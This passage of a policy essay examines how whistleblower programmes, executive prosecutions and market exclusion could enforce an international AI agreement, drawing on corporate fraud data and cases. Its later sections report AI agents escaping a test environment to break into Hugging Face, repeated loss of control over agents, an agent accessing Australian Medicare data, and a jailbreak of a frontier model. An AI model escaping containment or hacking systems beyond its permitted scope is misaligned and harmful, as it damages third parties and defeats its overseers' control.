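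### Who uncovers corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles on each case to find out who first brought it to light. Employees did so in 17% of cases, the media and industry regulators in 13% each, auditors in 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, in 7%. They did not count people who only added details to a scandal that was already emerging. They credit the exposure of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, to the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than to Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the whistleblower.

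Employees who reported their companies often suffered for it. They hid their identity in 45% of the cases they revealed. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person alleged that the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their job. Many said they would not report again.

These figures cover only discovered frauds, so they don't show how likely a fraud was to be discovered. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimated that probability by studying the former clients of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that had audited Enron and collapsed soon after it. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large listed American companies. They all had to hire new auditors, who were afraid of missing another Enron, and journalists and investors were also searching these companies for scandals.

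The study compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. It counted only misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, so the extra scrutiny could not have deterred it. The estimate assumes that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies and that the scrutiny exposed all their misconduct. If misconduct came to light at 3% of Andersen's former clients and 1% of the other companies, for example, the other companies would have been hiding two cases for every one discovered, and the normal chance of detection would be one in three.

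The actual result is close to that, a detection probability of 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45). The first assumption has good support. Before the collapse, Andersen's clients looked no worse than other companies on eight measures of fraud, and between 2004 and 2006 the two groups' detection rates did not differ significantly. The second assumption is probably too strong, because some frauds must have escaped even the new auditors, which would put the true probability below a third. The result also varies with the kind of misconduct, rising to 0.47 for securities fraud in general.

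If employees reveal 17% of discovered frauds and only a third of frauds are discovered, employees reveal about 6% of all frauds. This figure is rough because the two studies define fraud differently. In the earlier example, deterring a $5 billion violation by a developer with $50 billion of business at risk required a 9% chance of detection. Employees alone would fall a little short of that, but all sources of detection together would exceed it. Unlike an accounting fraud, however, a forbidden training run may not be worth exposing years later.

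### Paying for reports

Money seems to affect how often employees come forward. Under the US False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. Health care depends heavily on public money, so its employees are more likely to qualify. Dyck and colleagues found that employees revealed 41% of frauds in health care and 14% of those in other industries, and the gap remained after they allowed for other differences between industries. Successful claimants in their sample received an average of $46.7 million. The comparison is observational, so health-care workers may differ from other employees in ways the data do not capture.

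Protecting whistleblowers did less than paying them. Congress banned retaliation against corporate whistleblowers in 2002, and Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the ban had any effect, although their data covered only about its first two years. In a later summary of the research, they recommended wider use of rewards and noted that rewards in health care had not led to an excessive number of frivolous suits.

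Congress extended rewards to securities violations in 2010. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the sanctions it collects if their original information leads to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). National Law Review reported that the SEC paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 people between 2011 and September 2024. The table uses recent figures from National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results*.

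| Fiscal year | Tips received | Awards | Enforcement actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,000 | About $600 million | 784 |
| 2024 | 24,000 | $255 million | 583 |
| 2025 | 27,000 | About $60 million | 456 |
| 2026 | 26,000 | About $158 million | 348 |

In fiscal 2025 the SEC granted whistleblower awards to 48 people and denied them to 275, so about 15% of claimants received one. Two people sent roughly 12,000 of the 27,000 tips it received that year. An AI inspectorate that paid for reports would need staff to sort through them, and a hostile government could send false ones.

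The growth in tips does not prove that the programme exposes more wrongdoing, because nobody knows what people would have reported without it. Rewards also depend on enforcement, which fell by more than half over the same period. In one 2025 case, a whistleblower saved the SEC's investigators a lot of time but received no payment because the agency had collected nothing from the violator. Employees who hope for a reward therefore have to consider the response probability, as violators do.

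A whistleblower's reward can also depend on the size of the fine. If an AI law paid whistleblowers at the SEC's rates, a $1.2 billion fine would earn them between $120 million and $360 million. California's maximum fine of $1 million would earn them at most $300,000, which is less than many frontier AI researchers make in a year.

### Legal protection for AI staff

California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. These rules cover employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so they may not protect an engineer who works on a training run. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected crime or regulatory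 violation. That would include reporting a forbidden training run once national law implementing the agreement made the run illegal.

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an online channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has also protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act.

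The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover employees and contractors throughout the United States. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties, but it is still a bill. It would protect reports about serious dangers to public safety or national security even when the company had broken no law, and victims of retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay. Companies could not use employment contracts to remove these rights. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it and threatened to take their vested shares if they refused. The company dropped these terms after journalists reported them, and said it had never taken anyone's shares.

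None of the three measures offers a reward. If the 2002 law is a good guide, they may make reporting less painful for people who would have reported anyway but persuade few others. Scher suggests a cheap addition, in which declared AI developers would regularly have at least five employees from different divisions sign statements that no forbidden research was under way. Any of them who knew of a violation would have to lie in writing, refuse to sign or report it. Scher expects a highly competent violator to get around this, presumably by choosing signers who knew nothing.

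### Two employees who exposed weapons programmes

Mordechai Vanunu worked for about nine years as a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona, where he secretly photographed the underground plant that made plutonium for weapons. After losing his job in 1985, he took the photographs to the Sunday Times in London, which published his account on 5 October 1986. Experts the newspaper consulted concluded that Israel might have 100 to 200 nuclear warheads, far more than most outsiders had assumed.

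Israel had already captured him by then. An agent of Mossad, its foreign intelligence service, had persuaded him to travel from London to Rome, where other agents drugged him and put him on a ship to Israel. A court convicted him of treason and espionage in 1988 after a closed trial. He served 18 years in prison, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. After his release in 2004, Israel barred him from leaving the country and restricted his contact with foreigners.

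Vanunu spoke about 20 years after the plant started work. Israel had never joined the NPT, so it had not broken a promise under it, and it suffered no serious penalty. The Sunday Times reported that about 150 of Dimona's 2,700 employees had access to the underground plant. If 150 people had access throughout those 20 years, one public disclosure in 3,000 person-years would be about a 0.03% chance per person per year. The typical rate for secret weapons programmes may be lower, because Dimona is a case where we know somebody spoke.

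Vil Mirzayanov spent more than 25 years at the Moscow institute that developed Soviet chemical weapons and led its department for countering foreign technical espionage. His first newspaper article about the work, in October 1991, attracted little attention. In September 1992 he and another chemist, Lev Fyodorov, wrote in Moscow News that the institute had developed a new and more powerful nerve agent while the government was negotiating a ban on chemical weapons. The agent belongs to the family now known as Novichok.

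Mirzayanov had already lost his job. Russia's security service arrested him that October, and prosecutors charged him with revealing state secrets. He spent short periods in jail before they dropped the case in March 1994, and he later moved to the United States. His disclosure came about 20 years after the research began, and it had little immediate effect on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which governments signed in January 1993. The convention's members added Novichok agents to its lists of controlled chemicals only in 2019, after attackers used one against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England.

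Mirzayanov's punishment was much lighter than Vanunu's, probably because the Soviet state had just collapsed and he had supporters in the Russian press and abroad. Employees of a stable government would have more to fear. Insiders can also secretly inform a foreign intelligence service, as the Taiwanese scientist who worked for the CIA did, or defect, as members of the Soviet biological programme did. The public may not hear about such reports for years, if ever, so counting famous whistleblowers understates a government's risk of exposure.

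### The chance of one report in a large project

Even when each employee is very unlikely to talk, a large project can be hard to keep secret. Suppose 200 people know about one, and each has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of them reports it that year is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. That would just meet the earlier threshold for deterring a state from pursuing a modest and certain prize, provided the report came in time and other governments believed it. If fear of prison reduced each person's yearly chance to 0.05%, the chance of a report would fall to about 10%.

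But colleagues' decisions are not independent. They see the same evidence and work for the same managers, and a government can choose all of them for their loyalty. A first report may also encourage others to speak, while a harsh punishment may silence everyone. Suppose that in nine projects out of ten nobody would ever report, while in the tenth each person has a 5% chance of reporting. The average is still 0.5% per person, but the chance that a given project produces a report is only about 10%. Waiting longer barely raises that chance, because nobody in the other nine projects would ever report.

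| People who know | Yearly chance that each reports | At least one report within a year | Within four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.5% | 63% | 98% |
| 200 | 0.05% | 10% | 33% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 10% | 33% |
| 200 | 5% in one project in ten, zero in the rest | 10% | 10% |

A government can also tell fewer people what the project is for, as in the third row. AI may make this easier. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect, so a covert project might need very few human researchers.

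### Rewards and asylum for state employees

To encourage people to report covert state projects, Scher proposes secure anonymous channels, rewards like the SEC's, and guarantees of asylum for whistleblowers and their families. World leaders would also declare it a serious offence to work on such a project, even under orders. As a precedent, Scher cites a 1973 directive in which the director of the CIA told all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter.

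In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) also judged whistleblower programmes and staff interviews likely to be effective, even though they assumed the main violators would be well-resourced states. Interviews would reach people who would never volunteer information. However, Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee the interview to guard against misconduct by inspectors, and few people would expose a secret project with a government official in the room.

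The SEC's programme operates in a country whose government wants the information, and it pays whistleblowers with money collected from violators. A state with a covert project would be unlikely to pay a fine, so the agreement's other members would have to fund the rewards. Whistleblowers might also be committing a serious crime. An American who gave classified information to foreign inspectors could be prosecuted under the Espionage Act, and China can impose the death penalty for passing state secrets abroad in the gravest cases. A treaty could require its members to exempt reports to inspectors from their secrecy laws, but a government that was already cheating might well ignore the exemption.

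Asylum for relatives would remove one reason to stay silent, since a government can punish family members who remain behind. But it would help only people who could leave the country, and a government could confiscate the passports of everyone on the project. Vanunu was already abroad when Israeli agents caught him, so whistleblowers would also need protection after they leave.

Money may also have little influence on people who believe their country must win the race, or who suspect that its rival is cheating too. They might see a reward from foreign governments as payment for treason. A researcher who feared that the project would escape human control would have a stronger reason to report it. If incentives doubled each person's yearly chance of reporting from 0.05% to 0.1%, the yearly chance of a report from a project of 200 people would rise only from 10% to 18%. Raising it to 63% would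 require a tenfold increase in each person's chance, from 0.05% to 0.5%.

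## What prosecutions of executives and engineers have achieved

In 2020 Volkswagen agreed to pay €9 million to end a criminal case against its chairman and its chief executive. German prosecutors had accused the two men of telling investors too late about the company's emissions fraud. Both denied the accusation, and neither had to pay anything himself. Executives must serve any prison sentence themselves, but a company can sometimes cover their fines. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, lets a company reimburse an officer's fine if the officer acted in good faith and had no reason to think the conduct was unlawful.

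In the earlier example, a manager with a $20 million bonus to gain from a secret model and $10 million in future pay to lose had a break-even detection probability of 0.67. If the company quietly promised to make up the lost pay, the manager would risk nothing, and no detection probability would be high enough to deter them. If discovery also meant a prison sentence that the manager would pay $50 million to avoid, the break-even probability would fall to 20/(20 + 50), or about 0.29, even if the company kept its promise. But if only one discovery in five led to prison, the average penalty would be equivalent to $10 million, and the break-even probability would return to 0.67. The deterrent effect of prison therefore depends on how likely prosecutors are to win a conviction, which depends on what they have to prove.

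### What prosecutors have to prove

Executives of large companies rarely commit the company's offences themselves. They set targets and leave employees several levels below to decide how to meet them, so prosecutors struggle to prove that anyone at the top knew of a crime. American and British law have several ways round this problem.

Under the American responsible corporate officer doctrine, prosecutors in some fields need not prove that an executive knew about a violation. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the head of a small drug company that had shipped mislabelled and adulterated drugs, though he had no personal part in the shipments. In *United States v. Park* (1975), it upheld the conviction of the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees, over rodents in a Baltimore warehouse. Park had left sanitation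 to others, but he had the authority to correct the problem, and the food regulator had written to him about it. An officer can escape conviction by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

Park was fined $250. A first offence of this kind carries at most a year in prison, and judges seldom impose even that. Jack and Peter DeCoster, who ran an Iowa egg company that caused nearly 2,000 reported cases of salmonella in 2010, were each sentenced to three months in prison. An appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016, although the DeCosters maintained that they had not known the eggs were contaminated.

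The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after Enron's collapse, requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' financial reports. The penalties for certifying a false report are high, but prosecutors have to prove that the executive knew the report was wrong. Richard Scrushy, the head of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under this rule. All five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud, yet a jury acquitted him in 2005 after his lawyers argued that his subordinates had deceived him.

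Since 2016, Britain's senior managers regime has required banks to tell regulators in advance which senior manager is responsible for each part of the business. If a bank breaks a rule, regulators can fine or ban the manager responsible, provided they show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 over a botched computer migration that locked customers out of their accounts. A separate offence covers reckless decisions that cause a bank to fail.

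The Online Safety Act of 2023 applies similar ideas to internet companies. Ofcom, the regulator, can require a company to name a senior manager who must take all reasonable steps to ensure that the company answers Ofcom's questions truthfully. Officers can also commit an offence if their neglect leads the company to disobey certain orders to protect children.

| Law | What prosecutors or regulators must prove about the individual | Maximum prison term |
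|---|---|---|
| Responsible corporate officer doctrine (US food and drug law) | Authority to prevent or correct the violation, and failure to do so | 1 year for a first offence |
| Sarbanes-Oxley certification | Knowledge that the report did not meet the law's requirements | 10 years, or 20 if wilful |
| Senior managers regime | Failure to take reasonable steps | None; fines and bans |
| Offence of causing a bank to fail | Awareness of the risk, and conduct far below a reasonable standard | 7 years |
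| Online Safety Act | Failure to take reasonable steps, or consent, connivance or neglect, depending on the offence | 2 years |

A law implementing an AI agreement could combine these approaches. Someone senior has to approve the computing budget for a large training run, so legislators could require a named executive to certify each quarter that no run had exceeded the limit. Failing to supervise runs properly could be a minor offence, and lying on the certificate a serious one. Both offences could be enforced only against executives whom a prosecutor was able and willing to bring to trial. If a state had ordered the run, its officials might also claim immunity in foreign courts.

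### Volkswagen

From 2008, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised official emissions tests and turned up the pollution controls during them. The company admitted in its plea agreement that some engineers objected in 2006, and that a supervisor told them to continue and not to get caught.

Outsiders found the problem by testing the cars on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to drive diesel cars fitted with measuring equipment. In results published in 2014, one Volkswagen emitted up to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, although the same model had passed in the laboratory. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled the cars to update their software. California's regulator tested them again, found that they still polluted too much, and declined to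 approve the next year's models. By the time Volkswagen admitted the cheating to regulators in September 2015, it had lasted about seven years and involved some 11 million cars worldwide.

Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 and paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion. With civil penalties, settlements and buybacks, the diesel emissions scandal has cost it more than €30 billion.

American courts imprisoned two Volkswagen employees. James Liang, an engineer who helped develop the software that cheated emissions tests, pleaded guilty in 2016 and cooperated with investigators. He received 40 months, four more than prosecutors had requested. Oliver Schmidt, who had run Volkswagen's environmental office in Michigan, helped hide the software's purpose from regulators in 2015 but did not design it. Federal agents arrested him at Miami airport in January 2017 as he returned from a holiday, and a judge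 sentenced him to seven years. He wrote in a letter to the judge that he felt misused by his own company.

Prosecutors in Detroit also charged Martin Winterkorn, chief executive until 2015, and several other managers. These men stayed in Germany, whose constitution forbids extraditing Germans to countries outside the European Union. The ban does not protect foreigners, and in 2014 Germany extradited an Italian manager to the United States to face a price-fixing charge.

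In May 2025, after a trial of nearly four years, a German court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud. It sentenced the former head of diesel development to four and a half years in prison and the former head of drive electronics to two years and seven months, subject to appeal. The other two received suspended sentences. One of them, the former head of development for the Volkswagen brand, was the most senior of the four. In 2023, a Munich court had given Rupert Stadler, the former head of Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, a suspended sentence after he confessed.

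Winterkorn, who denies wrongdoing, has not faced a verdict. The Braunschweig court separated his case from the others in 2021 because of his health. His trial opened in September 2024 but stopped within weeks, after he had an accident at home. The court later suspended the proceedings because he was unfit to stand trial.

To be deterred, an engineer deciding in 2006 whether to write the software would have had to foresee prison sentences that were imposed 11 to 19 years later. The managers who stayed in Germany fared better than the two American prosecutors could reach. AI researchers from many countries work in the United States, so an AI agreement might at first deter those who live or travel there more than those who stay in their home countries.

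### Prison for price-fixing

Price-fixing is one of the few planned corporate crimes for which courts have regularly imprisoned managers. In the United States, the maximum sentence rose from three years to ten in 2004, and the average sentence rose from about eight months in the 1990s to about two years in the early 2010s.

Officials at the US Department of Justice say the threat of prison has deterred price-fixing. They report finding cartels that fixed prices in Europe and Asia but left the American market alone because the managers feared prison. They also say that defence lawyers often offer a larger company fine to keep an executive out of jail, and never offer the reverse. These are prosecutors describing their own policy, but the details are specific, and the bargaining would be hard to explain if executives didn't mind prison more than fines. Deloitte surveyed British companies and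 competition lawyers for *The Deterrent Effect of Competition Enforcement by the OFT* (2007), and both groups ranked criminal penalties as the most effective deterrent.

None of this shows how many cartels the threat prevented. *Cartels as Rational Business Strategy* (Connor and Lande, 2012) estimated that American sanctions of all kinds, including prison, amounted to only 9% to 21% of what was needed to deter cartels. Fines rose and leniency became more generous in the same years that sentences grew longer, so researchers cannot easily separate their effects. The review by Simpson and colleagues found no significant effect of punitive sanctions on companies.

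Leniency probably made the threat of prison more effective at deterring cartels. Since 1993 the Department of Justice has promised immunity to the first company to confess to a cartel, and to its employees if they cooperate. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Nathan Miller, 2009) found that cartel discoveries rose after the change and then fell below their earlier level, as one would expect if the policy exposed more cartels and fewer then formed.

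A cartel needs at least two companies, so each has to worry that another will confess first in exchange for immunity. An AI agreement would lack this advantage, because a secret training run can take place inside a single company. Immunity would have to be offered to individual employees, and perhaps to the cloud provider that rented out the chips.

The threat of prison deters little if juries will not convict. Britain's original cartel offence, created in 2002, required prosecutors to prove dishonesty. In 2015 a jury acquitted two directors accused of fixing the price of steel water tanks, although a third had pleaded guilty. Parliament had by then removed the dishonesty requirement, but only for conduct after the change.

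### Scapegoats, concealment and candour

Prosecutors find it easier to convict an engineer who wrote code used in a crime than an executive who wanted the result. Garrett (2015), in *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat*, found that prosecutors charged individuals in only about a third of the cases they settled with companies between 2001 and 2014, and that many of those charged were middle managers. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, American prosecutors charged only one person, the former test pilot Mark Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

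Britain's practice of naming a responsible manager in advance prevents a company from choosing its culprit afterwards. The company could still nominate someone expendable, so the law would have to require that the named person controls the budget for training runs. Junior staff can also testify against their superiors in return for a lighter sentence. Liang did so, but Winterkorn still did not stand trial in Detroit.

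The threat of prison also gives people a reason to destroy evidence. In 2015, after a company lawyer hinted that investigators would soon require them to keep documents, about 40 Volkswagen and Audi employees deleted thousands of them. Legislators usually respond by making the cover-up a separate crime. Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, concealed a 2016 theft of data on 57 million people by paying the hackers $100,000 and having them sign non-disclosure agreements. In 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing an official investigation and hiding a felony, and he received three years' probation. The threat of a separate charge works best on people who have not yet taken part in the main offence, because an executive who already faces ten years in prison for a forbidden training run may be willing to risk a few more to hide it.

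Prosecutions may also discourage honest people from reporting their mistakes. Aviation has dealt with this by separating error from crime. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator waives its penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but the waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes. An AI law could similarly waive the penalty for a miscalculated training run if the developer reported it at once. Regulators would have to tell miscalculation from intent, and a developer could report a deliberate run as an error while keeping what it had learned.

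### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident tested how quickly authorities would respond to a dangerous act by a frontier developer. It is not evidence about whether punishment deters, because nobody at OpenAI had ordered the attack.

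The intrusion was detected quickly, although the victim reported it first. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days after the last activity it later traced. OpenAI published its own account on 26 August and called the breach a "warning shot". Instead of suing, Hugging Face formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, considers this a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry.

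State governments were the first to use legal powers. In August, a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company "may have violated State and federal law", according to City & State PA (2026). Slabe reports that 15 states demanded records and tighter controls, and that Alabama issued a subpoena under its consumer-protection laws on 24 August. Clough (2026) reports in *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* that members of a US Senate subcommittee sent Altman questions on 9 September.

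On 29 September, the day of the White House accord, a legal nonprofit in California filed the first lawsuit over the breach that Nautilus noted. Florida had sued OpenAI and Altman personally on 1 June, before the breach, in a case about ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Florida's attorney general has since asked for an order stopping OpenAI's work on frontier models unless third parties oversee it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

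California subpoenaed OpenAI in October and sued it on 16 November. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of unfair competition, partly for misleading the public about its safeguards. It alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and later obstructed the state's investigation. OpenAI told the state Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. As far as is known, most of these were not successful attacks on anyone. No court has tested the allegations. In NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit singled out one company over a problem every major laboratory had found.

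California's case is civil and names two OpenAI entities but no executive or engineer, although the state can add up to 100 unnamed defendants later. It seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once, the two entities would owe $400,000, or about five minutes of revenue for the hypothetical developer described earlier. The total could be far larger if the court counted violations differently. The state has also asked the judge to confiscate any profits from the alleged misconduct and to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models. Either could cost the company more than the penalties.

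NPR reported that California's evidence in the suit includes incidents that OpenAI disclosed voluntarily. Other laboratories may therefore decide to disclose less, unless the law requires disclosure or protects companies that disclose.

### Proposals for a new offence

Slabe, a former policy adviser in Australia, argues that no existing criminal offence squarely fits the breach. A human who did what the agents did would have committed several crimes, but an AI system is not a legal person. American law can hold a company guilty of crimes its employees commit for its benefit, and English law can hold it guilty of crimes its senior managers commit, but both usually require a human with a guilty mind. To address this, the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis proposes treating an AI system's conduct as the conduct of the company that controls it. Slabe objects that a court would still have to infer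 the company's state of mind from a pattern of harmful acts, and that the company's guilt would not depend on how good its safeguards were.

Slabe proposes an offence of failing to prevent harm, modelled on a 2023 British fraud law. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the defendant had developed and deployed the system, including for internal use. The company would avoid conviction if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. It would bear this burden because it holds the evidence.

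No criminal court has considered whether current law can deal with such a case. Investigators might still find an employee who knowingly let the agents continue. Slabe's proposed offence would also apply to the company rather than its managers, so a conviction would bring fines, court supervision and public condemnation but no prison.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public statistics on a website of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance programme. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI noticed in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox. The government set up a taskforce to examine, among other things, whether anyone had committed a crime.

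On 10 November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review. One was to consider reforming the criminal law, with penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance" and possibly a failure-to-prevent offence, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law. The government plans to introduce its AI legislation in 2027, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. HeadTopics reported in *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* that companies would probably receive some protection from penalties if they reported incidents promptly.

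A forbidden training run would be easier to prosecute than either breach, because someone has to decide to start it. Its budget, chip orders and code would be evidence of intent. But the run might cause no immediate harm, so Slabe's offence would not cover it. Legislators would have to make the run itself a crime, much as export laws already make it a crime to smuggle chips, whatever the buyer does with them.

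### Scher's estimate of what a ban would do

In 2019 a court in Shenzhen, China, sentenced He Jiankui, who had created the first gene-edited babies, to three years in prison for practising medicine without a licence. China's criminal code had no offence that dealt directly with his experiment until 2021. He was released in 2022 and returned to gene-editing research. Most geneticists already considered his experiment unethical, so his case is weak evidence of how punishment affects researchers who believe in the forbidden work.

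Scher estimates that criminalisation would cut frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. He calls the estimate informal and does not base it on data of this kind or on any calculation. He cites Nagin's 2013 review for the general point that people obey laws partly because they fear being caught, but that review mainly concerns police and prisons, not corporate research. He also expects social stigma to reduce the research, but does not say by how much.

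Research effort would plausibly fall, since most large companies would not openly run an illegal business, but the size of the fall is a guess. Scher thinks the researchers who matter may number in the tens of thousands. If there were 30,000, and both their number and their effort fell by 90% to 99%, between 300 and 3,000 would still be at work. That is more than the 200 people in the earlier example of a secret state project.

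## What happens when a company loses its licence or its market

A company that breaks an AI agreement could lose its right to sell AI models as well as paying a fine. Suppose the hypothetical developer with $40 billion in annual revenue earns half of it from its newest models. If a government took those models off the market for 18 days, the developer would lose about $1 billion in sales, nearly as much as the EU's maximum fine. A year's suspension would cost it $20 billion. If it also had to give up its $5 billion gain, the break-even detection probability would be 5/(5 + 20), or 0.20, compared with 0.81 for the fine alone. These figures count lost sales; the lost profit would be smaller at first, but customers who switched to a competitor might not come back.

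Governments can exclude a company by revoking its licence, refusing to buy from it, or cutting it off from foreign customers and parts. They seldom do this to a large company, because its employees, customers and suppliers share the loss, and a government may be unable to reverse a mistake.

### Arthur Andersen

In early 2002 the US Department of Justice was investigating the accounting firm Andersen for destroying documents about its client Enron. Plea negotiations broke down, according to *Andersen's Fall from Grace* (Brickey 2003), and prosecutors charged the firm with one count of obstructing justice. Hundreds of clients left between the indictment in March and the guilty verdict in June. SEC rules bar an accounting firm convicted of a felony from auditing listed companies, so the verdict ended Andersen's main business. The firm had closed in the United States by August, according to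 the Cato Institute.

The court sentenced Andersen to only a $500,000 fine and five years of probation (Hamdani and Klement, 2008, *Corporate Crime and Deterrence*). The firm had taken in about $9.3 billion worldwide in its last full year, or roughly the amount of the fine every half hour. When it collapsed, 28,000 American employees lost their jobs, and most of them had never worked for Enron. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge's instructions had let the jury convict on almost no proof of guilty intent, but by then Andersen's clients and staff had long since gone elsewhere.

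The indictment may not have caused all of this. Clients rely on an auditor's reputation for honesty, and the Enron scandal had already badly damaged Andersen's. Some clients would probably have left even if prosecutors had never charged the firm.

### ZTE

ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, pleaded guilty in March 2017 to illegally sending American technology to Iran. It agreed to penalties of $1.19 billion, but the US government suspended $300 million of that, along with an order that would have cut ZTE off from American goods for seven years. ZTE promised to discipline the employees involved, but paid almost all of them their full bonuses and then misled American officials about it.

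The US Department of Commerce activated the order on 15 April 2018. ZTE depended on American chips and software, and on 9 May it announced that its main operations had stopped. Four days later President Trump wrote that he was working with China's president, Xi Jinping, to get the company back into business because too many Chinese jobs were at stake. He also linked the case to trade negotiations and noted that ZTE bought many parts from American firms. In June ZTE agreed to pay another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow, replace its board and senior managers, and accept American-chosen compliance monitors for ten years. Commerce lifted the order on 13 July, and ZTE ended the year with a loss of about $1 billion.

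ZTE failed to withhold some bonuses even after a first penalty of more than a billion dollars, but it replaced its leadership after less than two months without American parts. However, the seven-year order lasted only three months, and a president ended it for reasons unrelated to the offence, which could make a similar threat less of a deterrent to other companies. The case also gave Chinese companies a strong reason to buy fewer American parts, which would weaken the same threat the next time.

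### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the American developer Anthropic received an order that required it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, which it had launched earlier that week, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order also applied to foreign nationals living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably separate American users from foreign ones on that scale, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

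The order was a letter from the Commerce Department telling Anthropic that it now needed an export licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied to foreigners from every country. The letter did not specify which military uses the models made possible. Anthropic understood the real concern to be a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. The company had seen the technique used to find a few minor software flaws, which it said other public models could also find. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, later told Congress that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026).

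On 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The controls had lasted 18 days. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on release standards and report malicious activity, according to a letter from the Commerce Secretary quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

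The episode shows that the United States can take a leading model off the market within hours. It cannot show whether exclusion deters violators, because there was no fine and the government did not publicly accuse Anthropic of a violation. Kessler warned other developers that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process for showing new models to the government before release. CNA reported that OpenAI had delayed the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The delay may be a sign that the threat works, though OpenAI might have agreed without it.

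The order may also have been unlawful. Harvard Law Review argues that someone who sends a question to Fable receives an answer, not the model, and that the bureau has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The government could reply that foreign laboratories train their own models on such answers, which amounts to extracting the technology. An American company sued over the order on 23 June. Such orders deter developers less if developers expect a court to cancel them.

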